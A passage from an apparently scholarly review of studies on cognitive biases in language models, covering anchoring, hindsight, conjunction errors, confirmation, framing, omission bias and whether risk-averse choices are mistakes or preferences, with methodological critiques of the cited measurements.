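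A comparison question counted as anchored if the high and low anchors led to significantly different estimates and the index was above 0.4. For the irrelevant numbers, the researchers required a significant change that averaged more than 20%. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
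|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Larger models generally anchored less, and the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, but the effect did not disappear. Jhang (2026) reports in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that Takenami and colleagues (2025) also saw less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations.

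These figures include questions with no factual answer. Jhang reused the comparison questions and found that 19 of the 60 were of this kind, because they concerned matters such as bargaining or personal preference. The average index also ignores the direction of each shift, so a model that moved away from an anchor would still appear anchored.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and reached the less reassuring conclusion that anchoring consistently affects the stronger models. They compared the models' answers after high and low hints. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers differed in the same direction as the hints, whereas about half would do so by chance. According to Jhang, anchoring also persisted when Lou and Sun asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the models to ignore the hint.

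The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lou and Sun counted shifts by their direction, however small, while Huang and colleagues measured their size. GPT-4o's answers could therefore shift towards hints more consistently than a weaker model's, but by a smaller amount. Lou and Sun also did not test a reasoning model. As Huang and colleagues note, some of Lou and Sun's hints were expert opinions, and it is reasonable for an unsure model to move towards those.

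Plainly irrelevant numbers affect small models' answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) put a roulette result before questions about United Nations membership and calculated the probability that six older open models gave to each answer from 0% to 100%. The average answer usually rose with the roulette number, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

*Don't Look at the Numbers*, a 2026 study, found that numbers embedded in images strongly affected the scores that models gave those images. Six models scored 700 images, each containing a number from 0 to 10. The number explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. But a score is closer to an opinion than to a fact, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about objective questions.

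### Known facts and invented quantities

The African-membership question has become a poor test of anchoring because models can answer it without relying on the anchor. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) compared general-knowledge questions with questions about invented commodities, which the model could not have learned about. It used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. On the general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly zero in every version of the test. On the invented commodities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially returned the anchor as its estimate. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring did not reduce the effect.

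Bose points out that an index near 1 may be rational, even though it looks like extreme bias, because the commodity is invented and the number in the prompt is the only information available about it. In 3% to 4% of cases, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

When people know a little about a question, they give the anchor partial weight. Bose did not find this middle pattern in the model, but the experiment had no questions about which the model had partial knowledge, so it cannot show whether the model would do the same.

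*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites Owusu and Feldman (2026), who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if they are wrong, and remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if their answers are accurate. So anchoring depends more on confidence than on correctness. This is a serious problem for the claim that models are safe from bias on factual questions. A model might give the right population of a town when asked directly, then give a different figure after a user mentions a wrong one, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference.

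### Recent models on anchoring, hindsight and conjunctions

Jhang tested five much newer models in October and November 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Flash ran at a low and a high reasoning setting, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, ran without its reasoning mode. In the ordinary version of each test, the model had to finish with a single number.

For anchoring, Jhang used 50 factual questions, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang described the same anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator in one prompt and as a number from a reliable reference source in another. Jhang computed the index with logarithms, so that a doubling counts the same for small and large quantities. The example with estimates of 110 and 95 still gives an index of about 0.18.

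The table gives average results. The last four columns are in percentage points, and positive numbers in the hindsight and conjunction columns mean a bias in the same direction as people's.

| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable source" | Hindsight shift | Base-rate error | Conjunction excess, separate questions | Conjunction excess, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | −2.3 | under 0.01 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
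| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | −3.2 | under 0.01 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 | 0.01 | −4.0 | under 0.01 | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 | 0.22 | −1.9 | under 0.01 | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.0 | under 0.01 | 9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −7.8 | 0.02 | 13.0 | −2.8 |

Random numbers had almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 or Flash, but these models probably knew many of the answers. In a pilot with ten other questions, Jhang classed between 70% and 85% of the three models' unanchored estimates as already known, compared with 40% for gpt-oss-120b and 15% for Qwen3-8B. The anchoring results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too imprecise to interpret. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95, for example, has a 95% interval from −0.23 to 2.23.

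The supposedly reliable source had a much larger effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 means its estimates were typically about 42% higher after the high number than after the low one. Following a source can be reasonable, and Jhang does not treat this as bias. But both numbers were wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol had known most of the answers in the pilot. Flash at its high setting had known just as many, and its estimates hardly changed. A false figure attributed to a reliable source seems to mislead some current models more than a random one does.

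Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate, after learning an outcome, how likely it seemed beforehand. Jhang asked models for the probability of possible outcomes in 90 everyday situations. In separate calls, Jhang disclosed that an outcome had happened and instructed the model to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. On average, every model except gpt-oss-120b gave the outcome a slightly lower probability after the disclosure, a small bias in the opposite direction to the human tendency.

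This result depended heavily on the instruction to set the outcome aside. Without it, average answers rose by 48 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50 for gpt-oss-120b and 54 for Qwen3-8B, but by only 4 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1 for Flash at its high setting. It is unclear how much of the larger jumps is hindsight bias, because a model told that something happened may interpret a question about its probability as being about the present, in which case 100% is correct.

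Another of Jhang's conditions supports that explanation. The prompt stated that the event had occurred and then repeated the original question. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time, while Sonnet 5.5 and Flash at its high setting averaged about 75%. The models that seemed least prone to hindsight bias were therefore the worst at using the stated outcome, perhaps because they treated both questions as requests for a forecast.

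To test for the conjunction fallacy, Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches. One described Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide to birds. The probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club cannot exceed the probability that he drives a long-haul truck. "Conjunction excess" in the table is the first probability minus the second, so it should never be positive.

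When Jhang asked about the statements in separate calls, gpt-oss-120b rated the conjunction 9.6 points more probable than its less likely part, and Qwen3-8B rated it 13 points more probable. When one prompt contained all the statements, both models followed the conjunction rule on average. Similarly, GPT-4 failed the Linda problem with eight statements but not with two. The models seem able to apply the rule when the logical relation between the statements is easy to see. But software often asks for one probability at a time, so the prompt doesn't show that relation.

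GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash did not make the error on average, even in separate calls, but an average can hide violations on individual items. Jhang reports that Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found violations of the rule, which has no exceptions, in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements, compared with 58.5% of people's.

Jhang also tested whether models favour an option because it is the current state or the preselected default. The prompts asked for the probability that one of two options was better for someone, which is not clearly an objective question. Labels described as randomly assigned moved the average answer by less than 2 points in every model, while advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved it by 50 to 72 points. In this test, the models distinguished irrelevant cues from informative ones very well.

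### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by averaging several guesses. Jhang tested a version of this method on the same models by asking in one response for five estimates, with weights that added up to 1, and computing the weighted average.

The method did not reliably reduce bias. On prompts that had disclosed an outcome and repeated the original question, the average error fell from 24.9 to 20.7 points for Sonnet 5.5 but rose from 7.2 to 17.9 for gpt-oss-120b. Sonnet 5.5's error on base-rate problems rose from almost zero to about 1 point. The index for random anchors fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, though both changes in the index are highly uncertain.

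One likely reason is that five numbers in one response are not independent. The model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, and if an anchor influenced the first, averaging will not remove that influence. A follow-up with four models, of which only Qwen3-8B had been in the main study, found that asking for weights increased the error. The average error on base-rate problems was 5.1 points for a single answer, 7.8 for several unweighted estimates and 10.5 for several weighted ones. Taking a plain average of the same weighted estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the way of combining them did not cause the increase.

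### Testing a guess and giving it up

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or accept evidence that agrees with a belief one already holds. The model forms this belief itself, whereas in anchoring someone else supplies a number. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and let them test other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "numbers that rise by two" and tests only 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" every time and won't find out that the rule is broader. Only six participants got the rule right at their first attempt.

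Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned this into a game of up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted. Each game started with three numbers that fitted several rules. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits both "all prime" and "all positive", so a model that guesses "all prime" has to try three numbers that are not all prime to find out whether its guess is wrong.

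The researchers tested eleven configurations in 80 games each, including some models both with and without reasoning. Every configuration proposed more sets that fitted its current guess than sets that contradicted it. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and configurations that proposed more sets contradicting their current guess tended to succeed more often.

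Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure. Testing sets that fit the current guess is not always biased, because such a set can still expose a mistake if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. Reasoning also raised Qwen3-32B's success at finding rules from 33% to 41%, even though the number of contradictory sets it tested per compatible one fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Two prompts designed to counter the habit provide better evidence that it does harm. The first was an instruction to propose a set opposite to the last one in some respect, and the second was an instruction to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. Average success across the six reasoning configurations rose from 42% to about 56%. Across the other five, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second.

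Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, studied what happens when models are given contrary evidence instead of having to look for it. The problems resemble one in which birds normally fly and Pip is a bird, so Pip flies, until a later message reveals that Pip is a penguin. The researchers replaced birds and penguins with made-up words so that no model could recall the answer, and an algorithm computed the correct answer after every message.

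On problems of this kind, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when a new message supported its existing "yes", but only 3.5% of the time when the message overturned it. When the correct answer changed during the conversation, GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48%. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B did so only about 3% of the time.

Reasoning did not fully remove the bias. In cases where GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, should have changed its "yes", it correctly said 95% of the time that the new message weakened the claim, but it gave the correct new answer only 20% of the time.

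Stubbornness may not explain all of this. A model that calls a claim "weakened" and still answers "yes" may take "yes" to mean "probably". The gap between GPT-5.1's accuracy on supporting and overturning messages also shrank from 94 points to 25 on problems about properties that members of a category inherit. A general reluctance to revise its answers would not predict that change. No people did the task, so the results cannot show whether the models are more or less stubborn than people. They do show that a model can understand each message and still get the answer wrong when the question has a definite right answer.

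### Problems that models can now compute

The main reply to this view is that models now make almost no errors on problems that can be solved by a set method. For example, base-rate neglect has disappeared from problems that state the numbers clearly. Jhang tested models on 20 new scenarios like the disease-test problem but with different numbers, and even the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, was off by only about 0.02 percentage points on average.

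Working through the steps also removed a framing effect. In Jhang's follow-up with four models, some prompts gave the success rates of two groups and others gave the equivalent failure rates, but the models always had to give the overall chance of success. If 60% of people are in a group with a 50% success rate and the rest are in a group with a 40% rate, the answer is 46% under either framing. When the models gave a single estimate, their answers differed between framings by 9.2 points on average. When they were told to do the arithmetic first, the difference was zero, and the average error on base-rate problems fell from 5.1 points to 0.8.

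This reply is convincing for problems that a model recognises and works through, but a model can fail to do either even when the problem has a formula. Jhang also hid base-rate problems in short stories and asked for a single estimate, with reasoning switched off where possible. The average error was about 26 points for Qwen3-8B, 24 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 and 16 for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.07 for gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers. Some prompts used unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 7, but these do not explain Qwen3-8B's result, since its error was even larger on the normal scale of 0 to 100. An application that asks only for a number may therefore bring back errors that the same model would avoid if it could work through the problem first.

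The reply also doesn't cover questions that a model can't answer by computation, such as which experiment to try next or how far to trust a figure in a client's email. For estimates, decisive evidence is still missing. The newest models in Jhang's study ignored random numbers but could probably recall many of the answers, and Bose used quantities that were either well known or invented. A fair test would give current models irrelevant anchors on questions where they have some relevant information but not enough to be sure of the answer, such as next quarter's sales of a real company. People anchor strongly in that situation, and the findings of Owusu and Feldman suggest that an uncertain model would too.

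## The view that model biases often differ from human ones

A third view is that model biases often differ from human ones. The first two views mostly describe model bias as human-like, though they disagree about which questions it affects. On the third view, an irrelevant detail may push a model's answers in the opposite direction from people's, or in the same direction but much further. Models may also have habits that people lack. Someone who tests a model only for familiar human errors could therefore miss the errors it makes.

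Earlier sections described a few reversals of human biases, such as GPT-4's response to discounts stated as percentages. Kraishan makes the broadest claim of reversal, and moral dilemmas provide the best evidence that models exaggerate a human tendency.

### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan took 30 short decision problems, five for each of six biases, from a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In each problem, the model plays a manager. In one of the benchmark's anchoring problems, a marketing manager decides how much of a budget to spend promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment version, the manager is first asked whether the share will be more than 87%.

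Kraishan tested seven models from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model answered every version of a problem ten times at each setting. The signed score is the change in the average answer from control to treatment, as a fraction of the scale. A factor k is meant to make the score positive when a model's answers move in the same direction as people's.

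| Bias | What differs between the two versions | Average score | 95% interval | Kraishan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A question about a number comes first | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human direction |
| Framing | A percentage describes success or failure | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | A sure gain and a gamble swap places | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Leans the opposite way |
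| Confirmation | The manager has or has not already decided | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Leans the opposite way |
| Escalation of commitment | The manager or someone else made a bad decision | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Leans the opposite way |
| Availability | The prompt does or does not give a recent example | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Absent |

The anchoring score corresponds to a shift of about 16 percentage points on the budget scale. It was positive in all seven models, from +0.11 to +0.20. The scores for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were negative in all seven.

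Only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Each bias has only five observations, one per problem. Loss aversion has the largest average in the table but also the widest interval, because its five problems gave very different scores.

Most of these questions have no right answer, since the best budget share depends on what the manager wants. The exceptions are the availability problems, where the answer is the probability of an outcome. The results are therefore mainly about preference questions, and they suggest that anchoring affects answers to these as well as factual estimates.

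### A possible sign error

Malberg and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same benchmark. They tested 20 models on 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias, and most scores were in the human direction. The averages were +0.39 for anchoring, +0.41 for framing and +0.33 for loss aversion. Kraishan suggests the disagreement may come from averaging ten answers instead of using one, from the small sample of problems, or from testing newer models.

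There is a simpler possibility. In its most common form, the benchmark's own score is

m = k × (a_C − a_T) / max(a_C, a_T),

where a_C and a_T are the answers to the control and treatment versions. This formula subtracts treatment from control, and Kraishan's subtracts control from treatment. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's values of k "as specified". If those values went into the new formula unchanged, an ordinary human-like effect would come out negative.

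In the framing problems, the control version gives the favourable description. Suppose a model rates a project 5 out of 7 when told its success rate is 80%, and 3 out of 7 when told its failure rate is 20%. People's ratings shift in the same direction. With k = +1, the benchmark's formula gives (5 − 3)/5 = +0.4, while Kraishan's gives (3 − 5)/6 = −0.33. These are very close to the two published averages, +0.41 and −0.336.

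Anchoring might have kept its positive sign because the benchmark also has a more general formula, which measures how far each answer lies from a reference value. An anchor can pull an answer up or down, so an anchoring test presumably needs this general formula, with the anchor as the reference value. In that formula, k = +1 would mean that the answer moved towards the anchor. Kraishan's formula with k = +1 also gives a positive score whenever a high anchor raises the answer.

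Kraishan argues that the choice of problems alone would not make four biases lean the same way in all seven models. But a sign error would affect every model equally, so this uniformity is not evidence against one. The paper also says that a positive score always means the human direction, so Kraishan may have adjusted k. Anyone could check this by recalculating a few scores, because the code and scored data are public. Until then, the framing reversal is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

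A true reversal would also be strange. These problems ask the model to evaluate something described by a percentage, whereas the 600-person disease problem offers a choice between a safe and a risky programme. If framing really has the reverse of its usual effect here, all seven models rate the same thing more highly when it is described by its failure rate instead of its success rate.

A separate problem is that the loss-aversion score measures a consistent preference for certainty, while other tests in the set measure sensitivity to something irrelevant. The model chooses between a sure gain of a and an even chance of winning λa or losing a, and the two versions of the problem differ only in which option comes first. A model that always takes the sure gain gets the maximum score, even though the order doesn't affect its choice, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero.

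Kraishan suggests that the negative loss-aversion scores look like the choices of someone who maximises average winnings. That depends on λ. The gamble is worth

½λa − ½a = (λ − 1)a/2

on average, which is more than a only if λ is above 3. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as the better option on average but require only that λ be above 2. If λ is 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75a, and someone maximising average winnings would take the sure gain. Differences in λ could be one reason why the five problems gave such different results.

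### Longer thinking

Kraishan's results on reasoning do not depend on the sign, because they use the size of each shift. Reasoning models did not show smaller shifts than similar models that answer directly, which they should have if written thinking worked like careful human deliberation. The average size was 0.299 for GPT-5.1 with thinking and 0.243 without it, 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.301 for the Qwen3 reasoning model and 0.287 for the Qwen3 model that answers directly. The average was also larger with reasoning in the Claude pair. Across all four families the difference was 0.031, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157).

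Chance alone does not explain overall average shifts of 0.24 to 0.30. Even if a model picked all its answers at random, averaging ten per version would bring the typical shift down to about 0.11. But the loss-aversion problems contribute at least 0.1 to each overall average, and they measure a preference. There is no particular reason to expect more thinking to remove a preference, so the comparison is a weaker test of deliberation than it appears.

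The models also did not think for long. Kraishan requested thinking limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Claude Haiku used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at these limits, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model, which always think, used between about 1,300 and 1,600. Within these ranges, higher limits did not reliably reduce the size of the shifts in any model. Most of the models date from 2025 and several are small or mid-range, so the results give little evidence about a stronger model that works on a decision at length.

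As Claude Haiku and GPT-5.1 thought for longer, their signed scores became slightly more negative. Kraishan takes this to mean that the models moved further from the human pattern. If the signs are wrong, longer thinking instead made the models slightly more human-like.

A simple instruction may have reduced anchoring. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the anchoring score fell on all five problems. The average fall was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and DeepSeek-V3's score rose. The result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). A test that counts only the direction of each change could not have reached that threshold with five problems, since even five falls out of five have a two-sided probability of 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.063. The instruction is easy to add, so it would be easy to test on a larger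 set.

### Counting biased answers

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) report a much larger survey. They gave 45 models variations on 220 scenarios written with psychologists, and collected about 2.8 million responses covering eight biases. They coded each response as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The share of biased responses ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

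The scenarios include both questions with right answers and questions of preference. In an example for framing, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased and is also a mistake, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. In an example for loss aversion, the choice is between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the 100 coins counts as biased because the gamble is worth 150 on average, but that choice can be rational under expected utility theory.

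A count of biased answers can also give a different result from a signed shift. For example, three models might choose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described first as gains and then as losses. Model A follows the human pattern. A researcher who used only the gains version and coded the safe option as biased would record the figures in the fourth column.

| Model | Chooses safe option, gains | Chooses safe option, losses | "Biased" answers | Signed shift |
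|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| C | 30% | 70% | 30% | −40 points |

The count gives A and B the same result, although the description affects only A. It also makes C look the most resistant, although the description affects C as much as it affects A. Knipper and colleagues have no control version, so a reversal of this kind could go unnoticed in their figures.

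Random answers can look like bias under both methods. If a question has two options, a model that picks at random will give the "biased" one half the time, so a figure of 57.3% for a tiny model may reflect random guessing more than bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose at random. Its average signed score was close to zero, but the average size of its scores was 0.54, larger than that of any real model in their survey (0.32 to 0.41). This happened because they compared single answers, and two random picks are often far apart.

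Knipper and colleagues found that framing affected reasoning models less than other models of similar size. On the framing scenarios, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers about 18% of the time, compared with about 40% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers saw no comparable improvement on the other seven biases. Across all eight, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4.1, which does not, were almost equally biased.

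Kraishan points out that a model with a reversed framing effect would look resistant in such a count. But there may be a simpler way to reconcile the two studies. A model can solve the surgeon question by subtracting 11 from 100 and comparing the result with 83, so written reasoning should help. Kraishan's framing problems require a rating on a seven-point scale, and no calculation gives the right rating.

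### Inaction and the answer "no"

In moral dilemmas, models seem to exaggerate omission bias, the common human tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

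Dolan (2025) describes their four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. They also answered nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

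According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

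The models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Suppose a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" recommends staying in the first case and leaving in the second. In scenarios modelled on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, reversing the question this way produced an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

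A preference for inaction may be a moral view, and some people would defend it. But the habit of answering "no" produces contradictory advice about the same situation, so no consistent set of values can justify it. Cheung described it to 404 Media as a new bias that people don't have, so neither "reversed" nor "exaggerated" really fits.

Both biases persisted when Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas and gave them to the models and 474 more people. In the last experiment, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably came from the training that turned Llama into a chatbot rather than from imitating people in the text it first learned from.

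Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about those judgements do not hold, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted them. Cheung and colleagues address part of this problem by asking each question in opposite forms, and Dolan reports that the biases appeared with several prompting methods. But the size of the preference for inaction could still depend on the format.

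Other researchers also report that models exaggerate human biases. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in which models' biases in clinical recommendations were often larger than those of practising doctors. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. The effects were often larger than in people, and some appeared where the original experiment had found none. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue more generally that models amplify human bias.

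However, a larger effect size does not always mean a larger shift. Psychologists often calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within each group. If people's average answer moves by 10 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 0.5. If a model's average moves by only 5 points but its answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the effect size is 2. A model's answers to repeated calls usually vary less than different people's answers, so effect sizes tend to exaggerate how strongly a model responds. Cheung and colleagues report differences in percentage points, which avoids this particular problem.

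### Over-correction or caution

If models do show the reverse of some human biases, one possible explanation is over-correction. Their training data includes a great deal about famous biases, and developers train them towards answers that seem rational. A model that recognises a situation in which people go wrong might then go too far the other way. Kraishan suggests this as a possible explanation but has no direct evidence for it. Another is that models may prefer the safer or less disruptive option by default.

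A model that is cautious by default can differ from people without showing a reversed framing effect. GPT-4 accepted sure losses that most people would gamble to avoid. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, the DeepSeek models stayed averse to risk whether the options were described as gains or losses. The description did not change their choices, so their signed shift would be about zero. Caution would reverse the framing effect only if words such as "loss" or "death", which make people more willing to gamble, made a model more careful.

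Over-correction fits some results better. Malberg and colleagues found two strong average reversals among their 30 biases. People tend to favour whatever option is already in place, and to sell investments that have gained value while keeping those that have lost it. The models tended to do the opposite, whereas a generally cautious model should have kept the existing option. In the digital-twins study, models were instructed to imitate particular people, yet all except DeepSeek V4-Flash showed the reverse of the sunk-cost effect, which is people's tendency to continue with something because they have already paid for it. Business textbooks warn against all of these habits, so a model that over-applied their advice would behave this way.

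Over-correction doesn't easily explain anchoring, which is among the most famous biases but still runs in the human direction in both Kraishan's results and those of Malberg and colleagues. Perhaps models do not recognise an anchor in a question about a marketing budget, but that needs testing. Rational answers also became rarer when Bini and colleagues warned models about Kahneman and Tversky's findings, which over-correction doesn't predict. Neither explanation easily covers both the preference for change in business problems and the preference for inaction in moral ones. Models may have different defaults in different subjects.

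Researchers could better separate the two explanations by varying how easily a model can recognise the bias. They could present the same choice in its textbook wording, in an unfamiliar story, and with a sentence naming the bias. Over-correction should be strongest when the prompt names the bias and weakest in the unfamiliar story, while a cautious default should lead to the same choice in all three. Comparing a chat model with the version it was trained from, as Cheung and colleagues did, would not separate the explanations, because chatbot training could produce either over-correction or a cautious default.

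Another test is to show models invented findings about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 800 sessions in which GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5 read that people were either loss-averse or too eager for gains. Half of the sessions described a large experiment and half a small, less reliable one. After reading that people seek gains, a model that imitates people should gamble more, and a model that over-corrects should gamble less. A model that is just cautious by default should choose the safe option either way.

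## The view that many of these choices are preferences, not mistakes

The fourth view is that much of what researchers record as bias on preference questions is a matter of taste. Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when aims such as safety and profit conflict, no choice is correct in the abstract. On this view, a model that accepts a lower average return to avoid a large loss is not making a mistake unless its choices contradict each other, for example if it switches between two options when nothing relevant has changed.

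Readers who accept this view can interpret the same results quite differently from those who don't. In a 2025 abstract, Bini and colleagues described advanced models' answers to preference questions as "increasingly irrational and human-like". In the January 2026 version, they said only that the answers become "more human-like". Both descriptions require a comparison with people, but calling the answers irrational also requires a standard of rationality, and there are several.

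### Tastes and inconsistencies

Risk aversion is the clearest example of a preference. But switching choices between the 1,000 and 2,000 problems is inconsistent, because both offer the same final sums.

However, some switches between gains and losses are consistent. Given a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, most people take the sure gain, but they gamble when the same amounts are losses. Because the two problems lead to different final sums, a single utility function could produce both choices if someone cares less about each extra dollar gained and also minds each extra dollar lost a little less. GPT-4 took the certain option both times, which is consistent too. If the right answer is the one with the highest average payoff, most people get both problems wrong, giving up $200 on average each time, and GPT-4 gets only the gain problem wrong.

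*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes a clearer inconsistency in models. Cues with no bearing on the payoffs changed the models' investment recommendations, while their probability estimates stayed close to Bayes' law. A preference for safety can't explain the change in recommendations, because neither the payoffs nor the models' beliefs had changed much.

### One pair of lotteries under different standards

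In one of the lottery pairs that Chen and colleagues used, the first lottery pays $5.50 or $4.50 and the second $9.50 or $1, with equal chances. If the rational choice is the one with the highest average payoff, the second lottery is correct, and GPT-4's usual choice of the first is an error. Expected utility gives no single answer. If someone's utility is the square root of the money, the first lottery is worth

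½√5.5 + ½√4.5 ≈ 2.23

and the second is worth

½√9.5 + ½√1 ≈ 2.04,

so that person should take the safe lottery.

Changing the story can also reverse which option is better. In one of the business versions, Chen and colleagues turned the payouts into costs of staffing an emergency room. The risky plan costs $9,500 or $1,000, and the safe one $5,500 or $4,500. The heading still describes the riskier option as the one with the higher expected value, but a higher average cost is worse for the hospital. The safe plan is both cheaper on average and less risky, so only someone who enjoys risk would reject it.

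Expected utility allows the safe choice in the original pair, but its explanation is hard to believe when the stakes are this small. Suppose someone has the utility function −e^(−ax), which makes her attitude to a given bet the same at every level of wealth. She prefers the safe lottery only if a is above about 0.028. But then she must also refuse any coin toss that could lose her $25, no matter how much she could win. Refusing has a utility of −1. Losing has a utility of about −2.02, and winning can't have a utility above zero, so the average of the two is below −1.

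The economist Matthew Rabin proved a more general result, which Buchak uses against expected utility in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. If someone whose utility curve flattens as wealth grows always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Almost nobody would refuse every version of the second bet. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt concludes that a curved utility function can't fully explain plausible levels of caution.

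### Whether rational people must maximise expected utility

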